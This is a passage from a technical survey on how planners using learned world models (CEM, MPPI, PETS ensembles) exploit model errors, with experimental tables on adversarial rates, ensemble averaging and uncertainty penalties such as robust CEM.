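| LeWorldModel | Reacher | 137 | 64 | 47% | 0.37 |
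| LeWorldModel | Cube | 152 | 25 | 16% | 0.64 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | 104 | 15 | 14% | 0.71 |
| LeWorldModel | Push-T | 178 | 15 | 8% | 0.82 |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | 165 | 12 | 7% | 0.77 |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | 48 | 3 | 6% | 0.67 |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | 46 | 0 | 0% | 0.92 |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | 50 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |

Tian and colleagues also tested four combinations that used MPPI, and the rates for these four ranged from 7% to 68%. Seven of the thirteen combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%.

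The last two columns of the table can rank tasks differently. JEPA-WM's final plans succeeded slightly less often on Push-T than on Wall, but its adversarial rate on Push-T was less than half its rate on Wall. Most of its Push-T failures must therefore have been on problems that no iteration solved. This agrees with Jia and colleagues, who classed 23 of JEPA-WM's 28 Push-T failures as search failures.

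On Wall, Jia and colleagues found mostly search failures, while Tian and colleagues found their second-highest adversarial rate. Both findings can be true of the same problem. The model may score a failing plan above the working plan from iteration 10, and score a direct path through the door above both. The search would then have dropped the working plan because of a model error and also missed a better one.

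A low adversarial rate is weak evidence of exploitation. With 30 plans per problem, a borderline plan can easily succeed once by luck before the final plan fails. Tian and colleagues therefore compared the predicted costs of the failing final plan and the earlier successful one. The failing plan had the lower predicted cost in every case where a comparison was possible (61 on Wall and 21 on Cube), so the model ranked the worse plan higher.

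They suggest running the test on about 50 problems first. In the ten combinations where they did this, the planners fell into the same two groups as in the full test. But a sample this small can't give a precise exploitation rate. If a planner solves 40 of the 50 problems and its true exploitation rate is 16%, the standard error is about six percentage points.

The test has to be adapted for a planner that replans, because changing one search alters every later state. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts*, tested a small network trained to use gradients to improve plans. Each run replayed the same first ten commands of an episode, gave the next search 4, 8 or 12 updates, and used 8 for all later searches. The planner solved 9 of 16 cases with 4 updates, 8 with 8 updates, and 7 with 12 updates. Both additional failures occurred in the same scene, where the plan with the lower predicted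 cost failed each time. The method is sound, but one scene is too little to show how often extra search does harm.

### Comparing candidates within one iteration

The adversarial rate shows that a search went wrong but not when or why. For that, one can take a sample of candidates from a single iteration, execute them all, and check how well the predicted differences between them match the true ones. With $\hat c$ for predicted and $c$ for true cost, the regression is

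$$c_i - c_j \approx b\,(\hat c_i - \hat c_j), \qquad b = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat c, c)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat c)}$$

The slope $b$ is the fraction of a predicted difference between candidates that is real, on average. Any error common to all candidates cancels in the differences. The same formula works for returns. In the steering example, the predicted returns were 10, 8, 7, 5 and 2, and the true returns were 3, 8, 7, 5 and 2. The covariance is 2.4 and the variance of the predictions is 7.44, so $b = 0.32$. About two thirds of the average predicted advantage is therefore not real, because the model overrated one of the five candidates.

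In Tian and colleagues' experiments on Wall, this slope fell from 85% to 44%. The drop began around the iteration when success peaked, which supports the explanation that the planner selects mostly on model error late in the search.

*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline using rank correlations. For LeWorldModel on Push-T, the correlation between predicted and true cost fell from 0.40 among the first candidates to 0.23 halfway through the search and 0.04 among the final elites.

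The correlation between predicted and true costs shrinks when the candidates become more alike, even if the model is no worse. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) contains an extreme case. On an easy version of a task, where the candidates' true costs differed widely, a world model's cost had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the true cost. On a harder version, the correlation was 0.12 because the candidates moved the object by a median of only 2.6 pixels and their true costs barely differed. Keeping only candidates with a low predicted cost also lowers the correlation, but it doesn't bias the regression slope if the relationship is linear. The slope does become less precise, so it should always be reported with the spread of the true costs.

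A poor ranking among the final candidates is also harmless if all of them are good. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, measured how much poor ranking reduced success by executing the last round of candidates in 144 episodes per task. On PointMaze with JEPA-WM and a full search of 9,000 candidates, the candidate with the best score succeeded in 76% of episodes, and a randomly drawn one in 77%. At least one candidate succeeded in 92% of episodes, so better ranking could have raised the success rate by about 16 percentage points. On Push-T the ranking was equally uninformative, but better ranking could have gained only about 2 points.

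Scoring the images that the candidates actually reached shows whether a poor ranking comes from the dynamics model or the cost function. The ranking becomes much better if the dynamics model's prediction errors were the cause, and stays poor if the cost function would misrank the candidates even with perfect predictions.

How much of a planner's error comes from the model's predictions depends on the task. Zhang and Li measured how much higher the true cost was when the planner chose the top-scored candidate instead of the best one, as a fraction of the increase from a random choice. For JEPA-WM, scoring the real outcomes instead of the predicted ones cut this fraction from 0.61 to 0.06 on PointMaze, but only from 0.58 to 0.53 on Push-T, so most of the problem on Push-T was the distance in latent space. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a larger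 improvement on Push-T with LeWorldModel, whose rank correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.63.

On Cube, neither the predicted nor the real outcomes usefully ranked the candidates that Min and colleagues executed. Some of LeWorldModel's losses on Cube may therefore be due to its cost function. The adversarial rate includes these losses, so a high rate is not by itself proof that the dynamics model is wrong.

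### Signals that miss exploitation

All of these tests require executing plans. Estimating the risk of exploitation from the model alone would take much less effort, but the obvious measures do not work well.

The validation loss adds up errors that matter for planning and errors that mostly don't. Suppose $K$ candidates start from the same state, the model predicts the final latent states $\hat z_j$, and the real ones are $z_j$. If a bar marks the average over candidates, the mean squared error splits exactly into two parts:

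$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \|\hat z_j - z_j\|^2 = \|\bar{\hat z} - \bar z\|^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \|(\hat z_j - \bar{\hat z}) - (z_j - \bar z)\|^2$$

The model's error has two parts, a shift shared by all candidates and an error in the differences between them. Min and colleagues tested four families of world models on four tasks, and the shared shift was the larger part in 14 of the 16 combinations. In six of these 14, correcting only the differences improved the ranking more than correcting only the shift, although it left more total error. The shift can still be harmful, because it affects the cost in the same way as moving the goal. In a separate experiment with LeWorldModel, correcting the shift helped more on two tasks.

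Further training can lower a model's prediction error without improving the planner's choices. Lu and colleagues trained released models further in 18 combinations of model, task and training recipe. On their development data, the prediction error fell in all 18, but the selected plans became significantly better in only seven. The error fell by 23% in two of the combinations. On new test states, the training closed 57% of the gap to a planner that chooses by real outcomes in one of these two, and 8% in the other.

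Tian and colleagues recalculated the normalization statistics of LeWorldModel's TwoRoom checkpoint. This cut its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, while the adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%. The increase is small, but the fivefold reduction in loss clearly did not make the planner safer.

Lu and colleagues propose a better measure, although it again requires executing candidates. They fit the predicted costs to the true costs using the best shift and positive scaling, which preserve the ranking, and report the remaining error. When the correlation $\rho$ between predicted and true cost among candidates from one state is positive, this error is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the standard deviation of the true costs. Across the 18 combinations, reductions in this measure had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement in selected plans, compared with 0.61 for reductions in squared error.

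Predicted cost fails as a warning signal because the search lowers it for good and bad plans alike. Tian and colleagues took the problems that CEM had solved at some iteration and tested which scores could distinguish later plans that failed from later plans that still worked. They used the AUROC, the probability that a failing plan gets a higher warning score than a working one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

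| Warning score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the last predicted state to the nearest training state | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Novelty scores flag inputs that look unlike the training data, so they would detect exploitation if the model predicted strange futures, such as a humanoid floating in midair. In these latent world models, the predicted futures looked normal because the planner searches for a plan whose predicted end resembles the goal image, and the goal is an ordinary state. The predicted end of a failing plan was as close to the training data as a real image in all but one case on Wall and in 95% of cases on Cube. The combination of actions and predicted future was unusual, which a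 score that examines only the predicted states cannot detect.

Scores based on the actions did slightly better on Wall, where many failing plans used actions larger than any in the data. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were out of range, and the failing plans consisted of ordinary actions in an order that the model mispredicted.

These results are about detecting individual bad plans after the search. Using a penalty during the search is easier, because the penalty only has to shift the ranking among candidates for the same problem. Tian and colleagues built a round-trip check on this idea, and it improved the planners with high adversarial rates.

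### Tracing the Wall failures to their cause

Tian and colleagues traced the high adversarial rate on Wall to faulty position labels, which record only half of each movement. DINO-WM receives both the image and the agent's position, and it correctly learned the rates in its data, which were the full rate in the images and half that rate in the position labels.

To confirm this, they fine-tuned the model on corrected positions and ran the same CEM planner again.

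| Model | Success of the final plan | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.39 | 52% |
| Positions corrected with the simulator | 0.82 | 5% |
| Positions read from the images | 0.85 | 3% |

Additional training alone could not explain the improvement. On a subset of 50 problems, fine-tuning with the original labels gave a success rate of 0.42, compared with 0.84 with the corrected labels.

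A high adversarial rate is thus a reason to check the data before changing the planner. One simple check is to execute a few known actions and compare the movement in the images with the movement in the stored states. The repair in this case didn't require a simulator, since positions read from the images worked at least as well as positions from the simulator.

The label error also affects how far the Wall results generalize. Wall accounts for four of the seven combinations with high adversarial rates, and the 52% for DINO-WM is mostly due to this error, which a more carefully labeled dataset would not contain. The other three combinations involve LeWorldModel on Reacher and Cube, where nobody has reported a comparable fault. On Reacher, CEM still lost 47% of the problems it had solved.

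## Averaging over an ensemble of models

An ensemble is a group of models, often five neural networks, trained separately to predict the same dynamics. Random differences in training give the networks partly different errors, so if one network overestimates a plan's return, the others may not. The planner rolls out each candidate plan in several networks and ranks them by their mean predicted return.

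### How PETS works

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced the best-known planner of this kind, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). Each of its networks is probabilistic, meaning that it outputs a Gaussian distribution over next states. The mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ both depend on the current state and action. For each coordinate of the observed next state $s'$, training minimizes the average of

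$$\frac{(\mu - s')^2}{\sigma^2} + \log \sigma^2$$

A larger variance shrinks the first term but raises the second, so the network learns to predict a large variance only where outcomes vary a lot.

Some of this variation is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the system, such as sensor noise, and remains however much data one collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data would remove it. The variance that a single network predicts is a poor guide to epistemic uncertainty, because training constrains it only near the data. Chua and colleagues saw it occasionally collapse to zero or become extremely large on unfamiliar states, so they kept it between the lowest and highest values found on the training data.

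PETS captures epistemic uncertainty by training five networks on different bootstrap samples. Each sample consists of $n$ random draws, with replacement, from the $n$ recorded transitions. On average, it misses about 37% of the transitions and repeats some of the others. The five networks agree near the data and tend to disagree far from it.

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Record one trial with random actions.
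2. Train the five networks, each on its own bootstrap sample.
3. At each time step, draw candidates from CEM's proposal distribution.
4. For each candidate, make 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assign each to a network. At every step of the rollout, move the particle to a random draw from its network's predicted distribution.
5. Score the candidate by its mean return over the $P = 20$ particles:

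$$\hat R = \sum_{t} \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} r(\hat s_t^{(p)}, a_t)$$

6. Refit the proposal distribution, repeat steps 3 to 5 for several iterations, and execute the first action of the resulting plan.
7. After the trial, add the new transitions to the data and return to step 2.

Step 4 has two variants. In TS1, each particle switches to a randomly chosen network at every time step. In TS∞, it keeps the same network for the whole rollout, which reflects the assumption that the true dynamics are unknown but don't change over time. With TS∞, one can also split the variance of the predicted states into its two sources:

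$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat s_t) = \underbrace{\text{mean variance within a network}}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of the networks' means}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

PETS chooses actions by their mean predicted return, without using this split or penalizing disagreement. A candidate with predicted returns of 10, 0, 0 and 0 therefore gets the same score as one with four returns of 2.5.

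Disagreement can still affect the mean indirectly. If the reward peaks at a target position and falls off on both sides, particles spread around the target have a lower average reward than particles that all land on it. If the reward curves the other way, spreading out raises the mean. Later methods subtract the disagreement, so it always lowers a plan's score.

### The 2018 comparison of model types

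In 2018, PETS greatly reduced the amount of data a planner needed. On half-cheetah, it needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization, two algorithms that learn a policy without a dynamics model. On all four test tasks, it matched the final performance of Proximal Policy Optimization in under 100 trials.

To find out which parts of the design were responsible, Chua and colleagues compared four types of model:

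| Model | Captures aleatoric uncertainty | Captures epistemic uncertainty | Rank by final performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of probabilistic networks | yes | yes | 1 |
| Single probabilistic network | yes | no | 2 |
| Ensemble of deterministic networks | no | yes | 3 |
| Single deterministic network | no | no | 4 |

The probabilistic ensemble did best on every task except cartpole. The choice of model mattered more than how PETS propagated uncertainty, and more advanced propagation techniques brought only minor improvements.

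A single probabilistic network ranked above a deterministic ensemble, which is surprising because most simulated benchmark tasks have no randomness to capture. Lutter and colleagues suggest that the predicted variance helps because it has a lower bound, so a rollout always contains some noise, which makes the model harder to exploit. If a plan scores well only because of an error in a tiny region of states, noisy particles will mostly miss that region.

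The ranking also depends on how the deterministic networks learn. Lutter and colleagues confirmed that probabilistic ensembles did better when both types learned to predict one step ahead. But deterministic ensembles trained to predict several steps ahead did as well or better. On the walking task, the planner scored 869 with a deterministic ensemble and 750 with a probabilistic one. On the running task, it scored 465 and 158, respectively.

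### Independent and shared errors

The best-of-$N$ calculation shows how much averaging can help. Suppose each of $M$ models has an error spread of $\sigma_e$, and any two models' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the mean error is

$$\sigma_e^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

Adding models to the ensemble shrinks only the part of the error that is independent across models. The table shows the effect for 300 candidates whose true returns have the same spread as one model's errors. As before, the unit is the standard deviation of the true returns, and the true lead is how far the chosen plan's true return exceeds the average candidate's.

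| Members | True lead, $\rho = 0$ | Return gap, $\rho = 0$ | True lead, $\rho = 0.5$ | Return gap, $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| 2 | 2.35 | 1.18 | 2.18 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 2.63 | 0.53 | 2.28 | 1.37 |
| 20 | 2.81 | 0.14 | 2.33 | 1.22 |
| Unlimited | 2.88 | 0 | 2.35 | 1.18 |

Averaging five independent models removes about three quarters of the return gap. If the models share half of their error variance, averaging five removes only a third of the gap, and averaging an unlimited number would do no better than averaging two independent ones.

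Averaging works especially well against rare, large errors. In the earlier example, a model overrates one in 1,000 action sequences by 10. In an ensemble of five such models with independent flaws, a sequence that only one model overrates has its mean score raised by just 2. At least two models must overrate the same sequence to raise its mean by 4 or more, and the chance that a batch of 300 candidates contains such a sequence is about 0.3%. Small overestimates become more common, because each model contributes its own. The chance that a batch contains at least one overrated sequence rises from 26% with one model to 78% with five, but most of these sequences are overrated by only 2.

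In practice, the members of an ensemble are far from independent. They usually have the same architecture, and a bootstrap sample can't contain a transition that nobody recorded. Lutter and colleagues trained every member on the same data, varying only the initial weights and the composition of the training batches. Such members probably share three kinds of error:

- Errors in the data. Every member trained on Wall's faulty position labels would learn the same wrong rate of movement, and the ensemble would agree on it.
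- Errors from the architecture. If all members smooth out contacts, several can miss the same collision.
- Errors from missing data. Members often disagree on unfamiliar states, but nothing guarantees it, because similar networks can extrapolate in similar ways.

The planner that tried to push the ball through the bottom of the cup is a real example involving collisions. It averaged its predicted returns over five networks, but the impossible plan still scored best.

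### How many members are worth having

Lutter and colleagues also varied the number of networks in the ensemble. With deterministic networks, an ensemble doubled the reward on ball in cup. It raised the reward by up to 20% on the other tasks, but this made little visible difference to how well the planner completed them. Probabilistic networks gained more, and their ensembles clearly beat a single network on every task except cartpole. A single network never failed completely on these four tasks. Adding more than five networks helped little.

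The exception was the humanoid, where even five-member ensembles of either type failed. Lutter and colleagues conclude that "ensembles are not sufficient to prevent model exploitation".

More recent results suggest that larger ensembles can be worthwhile. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) added extra dynamics networks to an MPPI planner from the TD-MPC family. The area under the learning curve, which reflects both learning speed and final performance, rose by 10% with two networks, 22% with four and 33% with eight. The gains continued up to eight networks even though the networks share an encoder, which might have made the gains level off sooner. However, the ensemble also improved the targets for training the value network, so better planning may account for only part of the gain.

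The amount of computation an ensemble adds depends on its design. With deterministic networks, each candidate needs one rollout per member, so the computation for both training and planning grows in proportion to the number of members. PETS uses 20 particles per candidate whether it has one network or five, so extra members mainly add computation to training. Planning still takes a lot of computation, because a search over 2,500 candidates with 20 particles each requires 50,000 rollouts for each decision.

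Graphics processors can run the members in parallel, which reduces the delay:

- Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot navigating among obstacles. An episode took 1.0 second without an uncertainty estimate and 1.4 seconds when the planner also computed the disagreement among three networks.
- Evers and colleagues report 47 minutes of training per 100,000 steps with four dynamics networks, compared with 45 for the original planner. They kept the increase this small by cutting the search budget in another part of training to an eighth.
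- The planner in *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) rolls out candidates in five networks and takes 34 milliseconds to choose an action with a horizon of eight steps. TD-MPC2 takes 36 milliseconds at the same horizon. The ensemble planner saves time by scoring far fewer candidates, which it draws from a learned distribution over plans.

Lutter and colleagues did not test whether ensembles still help when the total computing budget is fixed, but the normal model allows a rough estimate. If running five members leaves time for only 60 candidates instead of 300, $m_N$ falls from 2.88 to 2.32. The true lead is then 2.12 if the members' errors are independent and 1.83 if their correlation is 0.5, compared with 2.04 for a single model with 300 candidates. The return gap falls in both cases, to 0.42 and 1.10 respectively. An ensemble on a fixed budget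 can therefore make a planner's return predictions more accurate without improving its plans.

### Average the returns before exponentiating

MPPI turns returns into weights with an exponential, and the result depends on whether the averaging comes before or after it. Suppose an ensemble of four predicts the following returns for two plans, with $\lambda = 1$:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
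| Predicted returns | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 10, 0, 0, 0 |
| Mean return | 4 | 2.5 |
| Exponential of the mean | 54.6 | 12.2 |
| **Weight, averaging first** | **0.82** | **0.18** |
| Mean of the exponentials | 54.6 | 5,507 |
| **Weight, exponentiating first** | **0.01** | **0.99** |

Averaging the scores before exponentiating favors plan A, which scores well under all four models. Exponentiating first gives nearly all the weight to plan B, which scores 10 under one model and 0 under the other three, because $e^{10}$ is much larger than the other terms in the average. The planner then relies on whichever model predicts the highest score, so the ensemble makes exploitation worse.

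Exponentiating first has the same effect as replacing the mean return with the score

$$\lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{\hat R_m/\lambda}\right) \approx \bar R + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat R_m)}{2\lambda}$$

where $\hat R_m$ is the return that member $m$ predicts and $\bar R$ is the mean over members. The approximation holds when the disagreement is small compared with $\lambda$. Disagreement therefore earns a bonus, the opposite of an uncertainty penalty. In the example, plan B's score is 8.6 instead of 2.5. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the score approaches the highest of the four returns. As $\lambda$ grows, it approaches the mean, and above about $\lambda = 7.4$ both orders favor plan A.

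A programmer can easily make this mistake by putting every combination of candidate and model into one list and normalizing the exponential weights over the whole list. Each candidate's total weight is then proportional to the mean of its exponentials. Rolling out each candidate in one randomly chosen model has a similar effect, because a quarter of the copies of plan B would get a score of 10. The same risk applies to planners such as PEARL, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. PEARL combines a PETS-style ensemble with MPPI and randomly assigns each particle to one model. Such a planner should average the scores of each candidate's particles before it computes any weights.

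A correct derivation can lead to the hazardous order. *Variational Inference MPC for Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Okada and Taniguchi, 2019) treats planning as inferring which actions are likely to be optimal. Its derivation leads to the mean of the transformed returns, $E[f(\hat R)]$, whereas PETS transforms the mean, $f(E[\hat R])$. For a convex function such as the exponential, Jensen's inequality implies that the derived weight is never smaller than the PETS weight, and the difference is greatest for uncertain plans. Okada and Taniguchi found that the PETS order performed better and adopted it instead. *PlaNet of the Bayesians* (Okada, Kosaka and Taniguchi, 2020) extended the method to a latent world model with a five-member ensemble, and its derivation again defined the weight as an expectation over models. Implementing that formula literally with exponential weights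 will favor plan B.

For CEM, the effect depends on the cut-off for elites. Suppose a planner scores each plan by the fraction of models in which its return exceeds the cut-off, rather than by its mean return. Plan A scores 1 with a cut-off of 3 but 0 with a cut-off of 5, while plan B scores 0.25 with either. The cut-off rises as the search improves, so plans with high returns in only one model could win in the late iterations. PETS avoids this by ranking candidates on their mean returns.

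Averaging the predicted states before computing the reward can also hide collisions that the models predict. If one model predicts that a robot will hit the wall to the left of a doorway and another predicts that it will hit the wall to the right, their average position is in the doorway, so the reward is computed as if there were no collision. Averaging the returns instead would count both collisions.

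Wang used an ensemble that averages the states predicted by three networks. The ensemble predicted better than a single network of the same design, with a mean squared error of 0.90 compared with 1.18, but the robot collided in 38% of episodes with the ensemble and 18% with the single network. This doesn't prove that averaging caused the collisions, because the planner's basic cost function included only the distance to the goal and the size of the actions, so it didn't penalize collisions, whatever the model predicted.

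*Generative Trajectory Planning* directly tests optimistic scoring. Its planner uses beam search, which extends the best partial plans step by step, instead of CEM or MPPI. When choosing actions, by default it scores each plan by the highest return that any of the five networks predicts. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose episodes end early if it becomes unstable, the planner chose plans that only one network rated highly, and these often failed. Performance improved substantially when the planner scored plans by the median return and used the minimum instead of the median for training targets. Because both settings changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much the scoring rule contributed. On half-cheetah, where episodes don't end early, the researchers deliberately kept the maximum because it encourages the agent to try plans on which the networks disagree, and the results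 then become training data.

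## Penalizing uncertain plans

PETS ranks plans by their mean predicted return, however much its networks disagree about them. Many later planners also subtract a penalty for disagreement. The penalized score of a candidate is

$$J = \bar R - \beta\,u$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean predicted return, $u$ is an estimate of its uncertainty, and $\beta$ sets how much predicted return the planner will give up for certainty. CEM then picks its elites by $J$, and MPPI uses $J$ in its exponential weights.

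Suppose four models predict returns of 12, 3, 2 and 3 for plan A, and 4, 5, 4 and 5 for plan B. Plan A has the higher mean, 5 compared with 4.5, but its standard deviation is 4.06, compared with 0.5 for B. With the standard deviation as $u$, the two scores are equal when

$$5 - 4.06\,\beta = 4.5 - 0.5\,\beta, \qquad \beta = \frac{0.5}{3.56} \approx 0.14$$

| $\beta$ | Score of A | Score of B | MPPI weight of A at $\lambda = 1$ |
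|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.14 | 4.43 | 4.43 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.97 | 4.25 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 4.00 | 0.04 |

Choosing B gains about 2 if the first model is wrong and the other three are about right, but loses 8 if only the first model is right. The penalty therefore helps when the unusually high prediction is wrong. Relying on this is usually reasonable after a long search, because the search favors candidates with inflated predictions.

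### When the penalized score is a lower bound

If $\beta u$ is at least as large as the error in the predicted return of every candidate, then no candidate's penalized score exceeds its true return. The planner can still pick a mediocre plan, but it can't be badly disappointed. For the chosen plan and any other candidate $j$,

$$R_{\text{chosen}} \ge J_{\text{chosen}} \ge J_j \ge R_j - 2\beta u_j$$

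The chosen plan is therefore nearly as good as the best plan whose outcome the model predicts with confidence. The guarantee is weak for good plans with a large $u_j$, which the planner may reject.

One can derive such a bound on the return from a bound on the model's one-step errors. Take a deterministic system with a known reward function, and make two assumptions. First, the model's predicted next state is never further than $u(s,a)$ from the true one. Second, moving a state by a distance $d$ changes the return of the remaining actions by at most $L\,d$. Now imagine following the model for the first $t$ steps of a plan and the real system after that. Raising $t$ by one replaces a single real transition with a predicted one, which changes the return by at most $L\,u(\hat s_t, a_t)$. At $t = 0$ the result is the true return, and at $t = H$ it is the predicted return, so

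$$|\hat R - R| \le L \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} u(\hat s_t, a_t)$$

The planner can compute this sum because it involves only predicted states. Setting $\beta = L$ makes the penalized score a lower bound. Yu and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind for MOPO (2020), an algorithm that learns a policy from a fixed dataset. They assumed that, for every state and action, the uncertainty estimate bounds the distance between the predicted and true distributions over next states.

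Ensemble disagreement doesn't always satisfy this assumption, because the members can share an error, as they would with Wall's faulty position labels. The constant $L$ is also usually unknown and can be very large near a contact. Designers therefore choose $\beta$ by trial and error, and the penalized score is no longer a guaranteed bound.

### Choosing the uncertainty estimate

A planner can measure disagreement between ensemble members in the predicted states or in the predicted returns. *COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the variance of the members' predicted next states, which also penalizes disagreement about things that don't affect the reward. *Efficient TDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) uses the spread of the predicted returns, which such disagreement doesn't affect. But if the reward is zero everywhere except at a distant goal, the members may predict very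 different states and still agree on a return of zero.

The estimate should also separate a lack of data from real randomness, because only a lack of data suggests that the model may be wrong. Real randomness, such as gusts of wind, is already reflected in the mean return if the model predicts it correctly. Penalizing it therefore makes the planner risk-averse, which may be desirable but doesn't correct an error. *Uncertainty Averse Pushing with Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Arruda, Jacob Mathew and colleagues, 2017) penalizes the total predicted spread, which includes both.

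In *Mind the Uncertainty*, Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023) separate uncertainty due to randomness from uncertainty due to lack of data. They estimate randomness by averaging the variances that the networks predict along sampled rollouts. To estimate the lack of data, they follow an additional rollout of mean predictions and compare the outputs of all networks at the same state. If they compared networks at different sampled states, the outputs would differ partly because the inputs differed, so the estimate would include randomness.

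A third choice is how to combine the disagreements at each step of a plan into one penalty. Suppose one plan has a disagreement of 0.1 at each of ten steps, and another has 0.9 at one step and none at the other nine. The second plan has the lower sum (0.9 against 1.0), but the first has the lower maximum (0.1 against 0.9). The bound above supports the sum, because errors at different steps can add up. Using the maximum makes sense when one mistake, such as a missed collision, makes the rest of the rollout meaningless. Arruda, Vlastelica, Wang and their colleagues all use sums.

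### Scaling the penalty

When the planner penalizes disagreement in returns, multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies both parts of the score by ten, so the same $\beta$ still works. When it penalizes disagreement in states, $\beta$ has to convert a distance between states into a return, so a value such as the 115 that Arruda and colleagues used in one experiment is hard to interpret on its own.

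Even for returns, the size of the penalty depends on how $u$ is defined. Evers and colleagues combine four dynamics networks with two value networks to get eight predicted returns per plan. They define $u$ as the standard error of the mean, which is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt 8$, so their default of $\beta = 10$ subtracts about 3.5 standard deviations. The standard error formula assumes independent predictions, but these eight are not independent because several of them share a network.

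Tian and colleagues rescale the penalty in every iteration of the search. Written for returns, their score is

$$J = \hat R - \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat R)}{\sigma(u)}\,u$$

where $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the standard deviation over the current candidates. This makes $\beta$ comparable across tasks and units. However, the ratio changes as the search narrows, so the score is no longer a lower bound with a fixed weight. If all remaining candidates are about equally certain, $\sigma(u)$ is small and the rescaling magnifies tiny differences between them.

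The right $\beta$ also depends on how many candidates the planner scores. In the earlier example with 270 familiar and 30 unfamiliar candidates, the average lead of the best unfamiliar candidate was 6.46, and that of the best familiar one was 2.97. Their error spreads were 3 and 0.3. If the planner knew these spreads and used them as $u$, the average scores would be equal at

$$\beta = \frac{6.46 - 2.97}{3 - 0.3} \approx 1.3$$

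With 9,000 candidates in the same proportions, this value rises to about 2.3 because the larger search finds more extreme errors. A designer who enlarges the search should therefore retune $\beta$.

### Experiments on avoiding risk

Vlastelica and colleagues added their penalty to a CEM planner with an ensemble of five networks. In BridgeMaze, a simulated task they designed, an agent must cross one of three bridges over lava. The shortest bridge is exposed to random gusts, and the longest has protective walls. The planners with and without the penalty used the same model, trained on data from all parts of the maze. The planner without a penalty succeeded in 58% of 50 runs. Penalizing the predicted noise raised the success rate to as much as 96%, but a very large penalty weight made the agent so cautious that it moved only slowly.

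This is a good result for avoiding accidents, but it is weak evidence about model exploitation because the penalty covered only randomness. The planner added a bonus, not a penalty, for uncertainty caused by a lack of data. In another experiment, a robot arm had to carry a box through an area where noise disturbed its grip. With the penalty, the arm slid the box along the table and lifted it only outside the noisy area. Here the planner used noisy copies of the true simulator instead of a learned model, so it had no model errors to exploit.

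Arruda and colleagues applied an uncertainty penalty to MPPI for pushing a box. Their real Baxter robot pushed boxes to a goal using models learned from 326 pushes, but without the penalty, because detours around uncertain regions needed more room than the arm could reach. They tested the penalty only in simulation, where MPPI without it pushed the box straight to the goal, while the penalized version went around a region with little data. They showed example paths but reported no success rates, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the detour makes pushing more reliable.

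Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, apply caution only to safety constraints. Their simulated robots must drive to a series of goals without entering hazardous areas or touching vases. An ensemble of four or five networks predicts the motion, and a separate classifier predicts whether a state violates a constraint. The planner, robust CEM, works as follows:

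1. Average the predicted reward over the ensemble.
2. At each step, count a violation if any member predicts one.
3. Keep only the candidates without predicted violations, and choose the elites with the highest rewards among them.
4. If every candidate has a violation, choose the elites with the lowest violation cost instead.

The table shows the number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three runs. Plain CEM and random shooting subtracted a large fixed penalty from the reward for each predicted violation.

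| Task | Robust CEM | Plain CEM | Random shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, level 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point robot, level 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car, level 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car, level 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

Robust CEM earned slightly less reward. The researchers also ran all three planners on one task with the same fixed models, and only robust CEM avoided every violation, so better training data can't be the only explanation. But robust CEM differs from plain CEM in two ways: it uses worst-case predictions, and it filters out unsafe candidates before ranking the rest. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

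### A sweep of β

Evers and colleagues recently used their planner, EfficientTDMPC, to test penalizing disagreement in returns. Besides planning its next action, the agent regularly reruns the planner on stored states and trains a policy network to imitate the new plans. It applies the penalty only in these reruns. The agent never executes the resulting plans, so it can't discover their errors by acting in the real environment.

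In a thesis on the method, Evers and colleagues tried $\beta$ values of 0, 1, 3, 10 and 30 on three tasks. Moderate values clearly helped a simulated humanoid learn to walk. On the other two tasks, from the DeepMind Control Suite (a standard set of simulated control problems), larger values made a dog learn to run more slowly, and the effect on an arm reaching for a small target was mixed.

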